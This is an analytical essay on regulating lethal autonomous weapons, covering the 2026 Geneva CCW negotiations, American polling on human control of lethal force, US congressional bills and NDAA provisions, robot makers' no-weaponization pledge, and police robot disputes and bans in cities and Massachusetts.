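Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates had to bargain informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts.

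At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the negotiators announced a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The states will not decide until the drafting is done whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and the experts will recommend one of the two. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their demands in the last hours. A Brazilian diplomat said they feared leaving with nothing.

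Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Thöni has a point, because the experts now have to draft an instrument by a set date. But the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, and a government that would not accept the word "protocol" this year can refuse it again. Russia could have blocked a treaty mandate without American help, but American opposition made it far less isolated.

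Treaty supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW. Governments tired of its consensus rule did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Supporters could probably get a strong text on autonomous weapons the same way, and fairly soon, but the United States and Russia would almost certainly not sign it, as they did not sign the other two.

### What Americans tell pollsters

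Campaigners also say that the public supports them and that this support has legal weight. They cite the Martens clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague Convention. Under the clause, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone could make a weapon illegal.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, tested the claim about the public in 2013 and found that about 55% of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. When asked to explain their answers in their own words, opponents tended to give moral reasons, while most supporters said they wanted to protect American forces.

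Michael Horowitz asked a version of Carpenter's question in his 2016 paper, using a convenience sample. Of the respondents who got no context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Others first read a scenario in which, for example, the weapons would protect US troops or were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. He concluded that opposition was "contextual" and that it was "too early" to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

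Carpenter objected in *how not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz's scenarios presented possible advantages as facts and left out malfunctions and civilian deaths. Carpenter argued that Horowitz had therefore measured how far people will depart from their conscience when an expert gives them a practical reason to. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had set out to test whether opposition would hold up against favorable arguments, and that it partly gave way. He agreed that unfavorable scenarios should also be tested and expected them to increase opposition.

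Carpenter and Horowitz both seem right about what the experiment shows. Carpenter's criticism means that nobody should treat the higher support as what Americans "really" think. But a real debate about fielding these weapons would include claims that they save American soldiers, so Horowitz's scenarios are a fair guide to how opinion might move.

Later polls give very different answers depending on the question:

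- In December 2018, Ipsos MORI found that 52% of US respondents opposed autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots commissioned the poll, which surveyed 500 to 1,000 people in each country, according to Amnesty International's *Public opposition to killer robots grows*.
- In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults about developing "AI-enabled weapons", a broader category. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48% were opposed and 39% in favor. Support rose to 53% if another country was developing them.
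- In summer 2025, 74% of 1,202 adults wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. The figure was 81% in 2024. These results come from the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- On 25 February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults for the technology think tank ITIF. In Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. When the same poll asked about "AI-controlled weapons", 49% supported researching but not deploying them and 21% favored deployment, according to ITIF's *Most Americans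 Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

The most recent of these surveys is ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted from 6 to 8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI regulation. Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults whether they supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered military system "can take a life". Of these, 53% strongly supported the requirement, 20% somewhat supported it, about 13% opposed it and 15% were not sure.

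In the same poll, respondents were also asked whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to take a life in war. 57% disagreed and 29% agreed. This result deserves less weight because the question called for a yes or no, but the pollster offered "agree" and "disagree" as the answers.

### Does public conscience support a ban?

Support for human approval of lethal force looks solid. It was between 70% and 80% in both 2026 polls, and Democrats and Republicans gave the same answer in the February poll. The treaty result is better evidence than an ordinary poll because respondents first read expert-checked arguments from both sides. Majorities found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the warning that enemies could gain an advantage, but most respondents still chose the treaty.

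The Gallup result is compatible with this, although the two seem to conflict. Many Americans apparently want all countries to give up these weapons but don't want the United States to do so alone. That would be good support for an enforceable treaty that includes China and Russia, but much weaker support for one that either could ignore, which is the kind campaigners are more likely to get.

Some of the majority probably also haven't considered missile defense. A strict rule that a human must approve every use of lethal force would forbid the Phalanx from shooting down a crewed aircraft in automatic mode, which even the ICRC's proposal would allow. People object less when a question mentions defense. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026) asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries how appropriate it was for an AI-controlled "defense system" to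 destroy enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. This was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country, but the average answer fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, so the average American did not reject it.

The dignity argument has less public support than the campaign's poll numbers suggest. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 Americans chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for a UN-backed operation against insurgents. Most were at first averse to the autonomous drone, but opinion shifted quickly in its favor when the scenario gave it even a slightly lower risk of hitting the wrong target. Telling people that military officers would take responsibility made no clear difference, and the experiment provided only limited evidence that concern for human dignity drove opposition.

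Jungherr and colleagues found that people with a principled objection to lethal autonomy were less likely to accept an autonomous defense system. But people's general views on whether AI benefits society predicted acceptance about four times as strongly.

Public conscience is a risky basis for a permanent ban. Most Americans now want a person to make the decision to kill, but many of them seem to want this because they expect a machine to make more mistakes, and they could change their minds if machines improved. The dignity argument could still be right, since a moral claim doesn't depend on majority support.

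## The case for writing limits into US federal law

Congress could limit the American military's autonomous weapons without Russia's consent or consensus at the Geneva talks. Supporters of a federal law mostly accept that the military will have these weapons, but they object to leaving the main limits in Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and two allied groups argued for writing limits into federal law in a letter to the armed services committees on 3 June 2026. They wrote that the directive leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined and that officials can rewrite it "anytime, with no vote in Congress". President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive two days later.

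The groups also quoted Vice President JD Vance, who had just told Air Force Academy graduates that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". If the administration believes this, a law requiring it should constrain the military little and would mainly affect later officials who disagreed.

The Pentagon responded to one such bill, by Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, by saying that it already complied with the proposed limits, The Independent reported. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon official, had said the department did not want "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". Supporters of a law care so much about its wording because "involvement" could mean that an operator approves each shot or that a commander launched the drone an hour earlier.

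### The 2023 bill on nuclear launches

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Buck was the only Republican of the four. The bill would have barred the use of federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for one, with an autonomous weapon that is not under meaningful human control.

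The bill would have changed little at first, because US policy already kept a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons. But that commitment was in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which a later administration can replace. The sponsors' worry that the commitment might not last looked more reasonable in November 2023, when the State Department dropped a similar one from its Political Declaration on military use of AI.

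The bill did not become law. Congress later adopted a weaker provision in the fiscal 2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. The provision is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Unlike the 2023 bill, it does not cut off any money.

### Congress asks for information first

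Congress held several hearings on military AI in 2023, and much of the discussion was about adopting it faster. At a House hearing in July, for example, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, urged the Pentagon to make better use of its data. On 6 December the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a closed forum on AI and national security with technology executives, former officials and civil liberties advocates.

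In May 2024, after these forums, Schumer and three other senators published a policy roadmap. They encouraged committees to consider whether to put parts of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law, or whether other measures, such as notifications about these weapons, were needed.

Congress began with the NDAA for fiscal 2024, passed in December 2023, which requires the Pentagon to notify lawmakers of changes to the directive within 30 days. The fiscal 2025 act added the yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons, and the fiscal 2026 act added a requirement to give notice of waivers.

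The 2026 act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to LawAI. Many were meant to speed up adoption, but the act also required a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. It set up a committee of senior officials to prepare policy on more advanced AI, including how to limit its risks.

These duties make it harder for the Pentagon to loosen its rules unnoticed, but it can still loosen them. The defense committees may hear about a change only after it has taken effect, and Congress would have to pass a law to reverse it, probably over the objections of the president who wanted the change. The public may learn nothing, because the reports go to the committees. Under the notice rule, which was written for situations like the rewrite Trump ordered, Congress receives an explanation of the change but doesn't vote on it.

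### What the Senate committee approved in June 2026

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved an NDAA for fiscal 2027 that went much further. It was the committee's first attempt to regulate these weapons in this way, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, with these main rules:

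- Human judgment: the Pentagon must design and use autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".
- Means to intervene: operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it at any stage, and take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it.
- Records: the weapon must keep data on how it selected targets and what its operators did, so that reviewers can check an attack afterward.
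- Testing: the Pentagon's independent testing office must ensure that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- Incident repository: the Pentagon must collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses.
- Nuclear launch ban: the Pentagon may not use AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Most of these rules came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Liang reported. The Republican majority accepted the language into the committee's starting draft, so the rules had some support in both parties. They also include large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. But Kelly voted against the NDAA because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency, according to O'Shaughnessy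 and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

Coons and Reed were partly reacting to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), Coons accused the Pentagon of threatening companies that "balk at demands to perform illegal acts". If Congress set limits for everyone, AI companies would have less reason to write their own into contracts, which would remove some of this conflict from negotiations.

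### How strong the rules are

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's provision would effectively override Trump's order by preventing the Pentagon from removing people from the kill chain. That claim seems too strong, because the duties on supervision, intervention and manual control in *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and only "when appropriate given system design".

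The Sandpiper, the imaginary Navy drone, searches for enemy boats after jamming cuts its link. Its designers could argue that intervention isn't "appropriate" for this design because nobody can stop a drone they cannot reach. A reviewer who accepted this could approve the drone without a way to recall it. The bill separately requires operators to keep a means of deactivating systems that misbehave, with no such exception, so a stricter reviewer would have grounds to refuse, and the bill leaves the decision to officials.

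The committee also tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a vague phrase in the directive. Its definition puts weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail in Level 1, and those that pose a moderate or high risk in Level 2. It doesn't specify how much judgment a person must exercise over a weapon at either level, so it leaves open the gap that critics of the directive have complained about since 2012. The committee's rules also include a separate section on human oversight of the use of force.

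In some ways the committee's rules would be stricter than the directive. An approval would last only three years, and existing weapons without a valid approval, including some the directive had exempted, would need a new review. The first review would come before prototyping, earlier than the directive requires.

In other ways they would be looser. Under the directive, three senior officials have to approve a weapon at each stage. Under the committee's bill, the under secretary for research and engineering could approve it after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or the defense secretary could choose someone else to approve it. The under secretary for policy would lose a formal say, although that office is the most likely to consider allies, escalation and diplomacy.

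The committee's bill also has broader exemptions than the directive. The directive exempts supervised defensive weapons, such as the Phalanx, only from its senior review, while the bill would exempt them from its testing and supervision rules as well. The directive would still apply to these weapons, but only for as long as the Pentagon kept the directive in force.

It is unclear whether the reviews would cover software such as Maven, which proposes targets but isn't a weapon. The committee applied them to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, but then exempted autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". If the exemption takes precedence, Maven would not be subject to these reviews, just as it is not subject to the directive's review.

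### What the committee left out

The committee had stricter proposals to choose from. The strictest with a published text was probably the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate by Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. It would require the Pentagon to name a commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. It would also cover semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend targets.

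Schiff's rule on lost communications would make the most difference in a war. Under it, an uncrewed weapon that lost its link could not select and attack anything that an authorized operator hadn't already selected. This would bring back a rule that the Pentagon dropped from the directive in 2023 and extend it to autonomous weapons. It would forbid the Sandpiper's search mode. It would also forbid the long-range drones for which the military case is strongest, so the committee had a serious reason not to adopt it.

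| Question | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Committee's bill | Schiff's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a weapon? | Three senior officials, twice | One official or a designee, twice, after consulting the vice chairman | Three senior officials, twice |
| When does it need a new review? | After substantial changes | After three years | After material changes |
| May it pick new targets after losing its link? | Yes, within approved limits | Probably, if reviewers accept the design | No |
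| What do supervised missile defenses skip? | The senior review | The review and most other duties | The senior review, except in crowded areas |
| May AI decide on a nuclear launch? | Separate policy says no | No | No |

Kelly's own Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would have barred the military from fielding an unsupervised autonomous weapon until the director of the independent testing office certified it. As part of the review, independent testers would have tried to jam or deceive the weapon. The committee kept a large role in testing for the director but gave final approval to the under secretary for research and engineering. This change is a loss because the under secretary's job includes developing new weapons technology, while the testing office exists to find out whether weapons work.

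Kelly would also have required the Pentagon to publish testing standards and set up an office to prevent and respond to civilian harm. The committee's bill does not list such an office among its sections, but it calls for a report on how the Pentagon is carrying out its existing civilian harm policy.

The nuclear ban is narrower than some senators wanted. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well, Liang reported. The 2023 bill would also have restricted AI's use in targeting. Under the committee's rule, AI could not decide to launch, but it could still help choose the targets presented to the president, who would make the decision.

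Liang also found the protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. The committee banned monitoring and targeting people in the United States, except for activities that follow "applicable provisions of law". A government lawyer who already thinks a surveillance program is legal would probably not read the ban as a new limit.

### From the committee to a final law

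Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the committee's draft took "initial steps". The group had asked for more in its June letter, where it said a human operator should approve every target, with enough time and information to use real judgment.

The Senate then failed to open debate on the bill. The 14 July vote was 50 to 46 in favor, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026), but such motions need 60 votes.

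The House Armed Services Committee's draft had its own sections on updating the policy for autonomous weapons and on reporting AI incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the draft did not do enough to address the changes in warfare. On 17 July Beyer, one of the sponsors of the 2023 nuclear bill, introduced a separate House bill with Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat.

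The bill's sponsors want to forbid strikes that are meant to kill unless there is "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). If the "or" means that oversight alone is enough, someone who watches a weapon and can stop it would satisfy the rule, and nobody would have to approve each strike. The bill's legal standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) notes that this standard is already Pentagon policy, so the bill would mainly give it the force of law.

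In the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, Allison McManus was still urging Congress on 22 October to add limits to the 2027 act. The text negotiated by the two chambers, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The rules described here come from the Senate committee's June version, and the final act may not contain them.

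### Would detailed rules age badly?

Horowitz and Kahn, former Pentagon officials who want lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is, object to the "dozens of pages of specific, micro-level regulation" in the Senate draft. They wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that misunderstandings about AI and weapons were already affecting decisions in Washington, and cited the draft as an example.

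The bills contain evidence for this objection. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select *and* engage targets by itself, but Schiff's definition covers one that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Read literally, this could include an ordinary guided missile, which engages its target without further help after a pilot has chosen it. Schiff also defines semi-autonomous weapons separately, so courts or officials might read the two definitions together sensibly. But Congress would have to pass another law to fix a mistake like this in a statute, whereas the Pentagon can correct its own policy with a signature.

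The committee's three-year approvals have a similar problem. Three years is a long time for a drone whose software changes every month, although it helps that the committee required testers to check later changes. The same period may be too short for a missile that nobody has modified in a decade, because reviewers would have to repeat work for little benefit.

Detailed rules could also delay useful weapons, especially if the Pentagon doesn't pay for enough people to apply them. The committee gave the independent testing office more work in the same year that the Pentagon proposed a deep cut to the office's budget. If both took effect, programs could wait for testers, and commanders would blame the law. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds the Senate sometimes more rigid than the House on defense innovation, though this judgment covers the two bills as a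 whole.

Supporters have a good reply about the amount of regulation. Much of the committee's language, including many of its testing requirements, comes from the 2023 directive, which the Pentagon already has to follow, so the new burden is smaller than the page count suggests. Congress also passes an NDAA every year, which gives it a regular opportunity to correct mistakes. But lawmakers have to agree on the correction, and the July vote shows that even starting a debate can be difficult.

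In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), Senators Coons and Reed argue that oversight makes lasting, confident adoption possible and is "not a brake on adoption." This is plausible, since soldiers may refuse to rely on a weapon they don't trust and a serious accident could stop a whole program. But the senators give no example of oversight speeding up a weapon's adoption.

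They also tried to avoid a rule that would outlive its purpose. Their summary requires a manual override only until AI systems become about as reliable as systems with people in them. The law could then loosen as the technology improved, but somebody would have to decide how to measure reliability and when a weapon was reliable enough. This approach also treats human control as a temporary safety measure, which people who object on principle to machines killing would not accept.

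Horowitz and Kahn's objection seems stronger against detailed testing rules than against basic limits. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is unlikely to become outdated when image classifiers improve. The same is true of a duty to report accidents or to have someone outside the program review a weapon. Congress could put the ban and these duties in a short law and leave the test methods to the Pentagon, which would still have to explain any changes.

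### Would a law legitimize the weapons?

People who want a ban on autonomous weapons could object that Congress would be accepting the weapons by regulating them, and that this might make a later ban harder to win.

The committee's text partly supports this objection. Liang describes it as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. Its first sentence would make it official policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI to the extent practicable, with appropriate human oversight. The same bill orders the Pentagon to prepare for using AI agents "at scale and speed", according to Breaking Defense (2026). If it became law, officials could cite it to justify fielding a doubtful weapon. Coons and Reed, both Democrats, included the same policy aim in their own bill, arguing that China and Russia are moving quickly.

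Supporters of a law can reply that the Pentagon already permits these weapons and, without a statute, can go on permitting them under whatever limits it chooses, so refusing to regulate them would not keep any of them out of service. This is a convincing argument for the limits, but it does not justify the instruction to maximize use, which Congress could delete without weakening any of the safeguards.

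A law could affect the treaty talks in Geneva. If Congress wrote "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, American diplomats would have a stronger reason to resist "meaningful human control", because they could say that Congress had chosen the other standard. A law that required human approval for attacks on people would instead bring their position much closer to that of the Red Cross.

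## The case against arming general-purpose and police robots

The defense bills in Congress deal with the military, so they would not stop a police department from arming a robot or a private buyer from mounting a gun on one. Six robot makers, civil liberties groups and some state legislators want rules for these cases too. They argue that robots sold for civilian work should not carry weapons, whether a person or a computer controls them. Hardly anyone in these debates defends a private citizen's right to own an armed robot, so most of the disagreement is about the police.

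### The open letter of October 2022

Six companies made the case against arming general-purpose robots in an open letter on 6 October 2022, ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. Five of them make robots: Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, the Chinese company Unitree, and Boston Dynamics, whose Spot is probably the best-known robot dog. The sixth, Open Robotics, develops free software that many other companies use in their robots.

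The signatories promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support anyone else who did. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to "explore" technical features that would reduce the risk. The promise not to arm robots is firm, but a company could keep the promises about customers and technical features while doing very little.

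The companies argued that their robots were becoming cheap and easy to operate and could reach places where people live and work, so adding weapons would create new dangers. They also argued that armed robots would damage public trust in robots generally. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said that for society to accept the technology, "the public needs to know they can trust it" (Crowe, 2022, *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*).

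The letter's timing had a lot to do with several videos that had spread that year of people firing guns from robot dogs. Crowe noted that some of the robots came from companies that signed the letter. Bloomberg Government's *Killer Robots Targeted in Statehouses From Boston to Sacramento* (2024) describes the manufacturers' later support for state bans as part of a "public-relations battle" against the people who post such videos.

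The companies had a commercial interest in their pledge. A factory manager may not want to use a robot dog if the staff have seen the same model shoot at targets. That interest doesn't make the companies' argument wrong, and it probably makes the pledge more reliable as long as civilian customers are worth more to them than armies.

### What the letter left open

The signatories added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. This seems to mean only that the companies declined to criticize weapons that governments already had. Their promise about their own robots made no exception for government customers, so Boston Dynamics would have to refuse if the Army asked it to put a rifle on Spot. Ventresca (2022), in *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*, read the statement more broadly, to mean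 that the companies still saw a use for armed robots as long as private citizens and companies didn't have them.

The pledge does not rule out working with armies, as Stop Killer Robots objected. Boston Dynamics has pitched its robots for military inspection, rescue and logistics, and could continue to do so under the pledge. A signatory could also design a new robot purely as a weapon, since it would not be "general-purpose". The pledge binds only the companies that signed it, and Boston Dynamics' owner, the carmaker Hyundai, has another subsidiary that develops tanks and uncrewed weapons.

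The most important company not to sign was Ghost Robotics, which makes the robot dogs that the US military has most often armed in trials. Its chief executive at the time, Jiren Parikh, said the company would not tell government customers how to use its robots, although it sold only to the United States and its allies. Tesla, which had just shown a prototype humanoid, didn't sign either.

### What happened to the signatories' robots

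At least one signatory's robot has carried a weapon since the letter. The robot dog that US Marines armed in September 2023 was apparently made by Unitree, which had signed the letter eleven months earlier. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise in Cambodia, and observers thought it was also a Unitree model. It is unclear whether Unitree knew about either robot beforehand or did anything afterward.

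These cases are good evidence that the promise to review customers does little to prevent people from arming a cheap robot that anyone can order. They don't prove that Unitree broke that promise, because an army can buy a consumer robot through a reseller. Boston Dynamics can more easily keep track of its robots. Spot went on sale in 2020 for $74,500, mostly to organizations that need the company's support afterward. No armed Spot seems to have attracted wide attention since the letter.

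Open Robotics acknowledged in Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) that its permissive software licenses make it "difficult, if not impossible" to keep its work out of weapons. Its pledge therefore amounts to withholding its expertise and labor from people who build weapons.

Private parties have also continued to arm robots. In *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), the law firm Mintz mentions Americans who sell robots with flamethrowers and mount machine guns on robot dogs.

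In testimony to state legislators, *Support H.4103 & S.2483 The Responsible Robotics Act* (2023), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts called robot makers' pledges "symbolically important" but insufficient, because other companies had been less careful and individuals could do as they liked. It cited a Connecticut teenager who had mounted a handgun on a drone in 2015. The robot makers had also asked lawmakers in their letter to prohibit misuse.

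### Dallas and San Francisco

On the night of 7 July 2016, a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After hours of failed negotiations, police killed him with an explosive carried in by a bomb-disposal robot. The ACLU describes this as the first known case of American police using a robot to kill.

Police commanders chose the target and a person triggered the explosive, so the robot had no part in the decision. This met the demand that a human approve each use of lethal force, which is why critics of police robots say that human control alone doesn't settle whether robots should be armed.

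On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for deadly force as a last resort, when lives were at imminent risk. The board voted because a California law requires police departments to get approval from local politicians for their military-style equipment, and the city's police had included robots in their proposed policy. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might send in a robot carrying explosives, as Dallas police had.

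Protests followed, and a week later the supervisors reversed their decision. They temporarily banned the use of deadly force by robots and sent the question back to a committee. The robots stayed in service for jobs such as inspecting suspected bombs.

### The police case and the reply

The police case for using robots starts with the danger to officers. Someone has to approach an armed person behind a barricaded door, and if a robot does it, no officer can be shot in the approach. Hostages may benefit too, since police can learn what is happening inside without storming the building.

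Operating a robot from a distance may even prevent some shootings. An officer in a hallway who sees a hand move toward a waistband has perhaps a second to decide whether to fire. An operator watching through a robot's camera can wait to see what the person pulls out, because waiting risks only the machine.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a version of this argument in 2024 when he vetoed a ban on armed robots. He wrote that police sometimes use remotely operated robots "to deploy less-lethal force" against armed and barricaded suspects, according to Putman in *Calif. governor vetoes bill that would prohibit weaponized drones*. POLICE Magazine noted that this repeated the police lobby's argument almost word for word. It is a reasonable argument for letting a robot carry tear gas into a building, but not for letting one carry explosives to kill someone. A legislature could allow tear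 gas and still ban explosives.

Critics reply that distance makes force easier to use. Police may generally use deadly force when someone's life is in immediate danger. If the suspect can reach only the robot, officers have less reason to kill and more time to negotiate, but they can also use force to end the standoff early without risk to themselves. An operator watching through a camera may also miss a surrender that an officer in the room would notice.

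There is little evidence on whether robots lower the threshold for lethal force. Ten years later, Dallas still seems to be the only well-known case of American police deliberately killing someone with a robot, so the threshold has not collapsed. But few departments have had a policy that allows such killings, and the public reaction in San Francisco may have discouraged others from asking for one. The fear may be more realistic for less-lethal weapons. Officers would probably be more willing to use a robot to fire pepper spray than to deliver a bomb, and in 2014 a South African company was already advertising a drone that fired pepper-spray bullets for crowd control.

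Critics also worry that equipment bought for emergencies will end up in everyday use. A good precedent is SWAT teams, which American police set up for snipers and sieges and later used mostly to serve search warrants.

### Robot dogs in New York and Los Angeles

The disputes in New York and Los Angeles in 2023 were about this kind of spread. The robots in both cities were unarmed Spots.

In 2021, New York's police canceled a $94,000 lease for Spot, a robot dog, after a public outcry over privacy and aggressive displays of force, according to Ventresca. In April 2023, Mayor Eric Adams brought the robot dog back, with a plan to buy two for about $750,000. Adams, a former police captain, said they could save lives in hostage situations and other emergencies. Privacy groups called them a waste of money and another tool for watching people. A week later, the city's fire department sent its own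 robot dog into a collapsed parking garage that was too unstable for firefighters.

In May 2023, after months of argument, the Los Angeles City Council voted 8 to 4 to accept a Spot worth about $278,000 that a private police charity had offered the police department. The police said that only the SWAT team would use the robot, and that it would not carry weapons or use facial recognition. The council asked for regular reports on its use. Opponents expected the police to use it mainly in Black and Latino neighborhoods, and doubted that the limits would last.

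Both sides had a point. A city should want a robot for places like the garage, and it is hard to object to an unarmed robot that opens a door. But the limits in Los Angeles came largely from police policy, which a later chief could change. Boston Dynamics' terms and pledge add some protection, since the company would not support a department that armed a Spot, but the department could buy its next robot from another company. A law against arming robots that covered the police would apply whichever company made the robot, and Massachusetts was the first state to consider one for robots in general.

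### The Massachusetts bill

In September 2023, Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore, both Democrats, filed *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* in the Massachusetts Legislature. The bill would have made it illegal to make, modify, sell, transfer or operate a ground robot or drone with a weapon on it. Weapons included firearms, stun guns, chemical irritants and explosives. The bill would also have banned using any robot, armed or not, to threaten, criminally harass or physically restrain someone.

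The ban applied to people "whether or not acting under color of law", so it covered the police. They could use an armed robot only to dispose of explosives, to train for that work, or to destroy property when someone's life was in imminent danger. The ACLU gave the example of blowing open a door. A killing like the one in Dallas would have been illegal, because the exception for imminent danger covered only damage to property.

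The bill exempted defense companies working under Pentagon contracts. The state attorney general could also grant waivers for other defense work and for companies testing ways to prevent robots from being armed.

The bill had an unusual mix of backers: Boston Dynamics, which is based in Massachusetts; the ACLU; the industry group MassRobotics; and the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a trade body for makers of drones and robots. Boston Dynamics said the bill would protect the public and "bring stability to an emerging market". The company went further here than in the open letter, where it had avoided criticizing the tools police already use.

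In July 2024 the judiciary committee endorsed a new draft of the bill, and the state Senate adopted a ban as an amendment to a large economic bill, according to Senator Michael Moore's *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences, Climate Tech, A.I.* But the ban did not become law, and the standalone bill expired in a House committee at the end of the year.

Sabadosa tried again in 2025, with prison sentences in place of fines. On 20 May 2026 the state House passed a revised version, Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), by 155 votes to 1. The two texts differ in ways that matter:

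| Question | 2023 bill | 2026 House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a first offense | A fine of $5,000 to $25,000 | At least 18 months in prison, up to five years |
| Is possession illegal? | Not by itself | Yes |
| May police use a robot to kill? | No | Apparently not |
| When do police need a warrant? | When they use a ground robot where an officer would need one | The same, but only for a robot or drone with a weapon or bomb-disposal tool |
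| Who else may get a waiver? | Defense and robotics companies | Also people with educational or entertainment projects |

The warrant rule became weaker, and in the bill's text it applies only to robots that carry a weapon or a "disrupter", the tool that bomb squads use to break up explosives. Michael Day, who chairs the judiciary committee, however, told the House that police would need a warrant to send any drone or robot where an officer would need one to enter, according to Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026). The rule in the text does not cover unarmed robot dogs with cameras, the kind that caused the arguments in New York and Los Angeles, though the Constitution's limits on searches would still apply to them.

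The legislators also dropped the phrase "whether or not acting under color of law" from the main ban, though they kept it in the part about threats and harassment. A police lawyer could argue that the ban therefore no longer covers officers. This reading is probably wrong, since the bill lists the few things police may do with armed robots, and the list would be pointless if the ban didn't apply to them. But the legislators could easily have prevented this argument by keeping the phrase.

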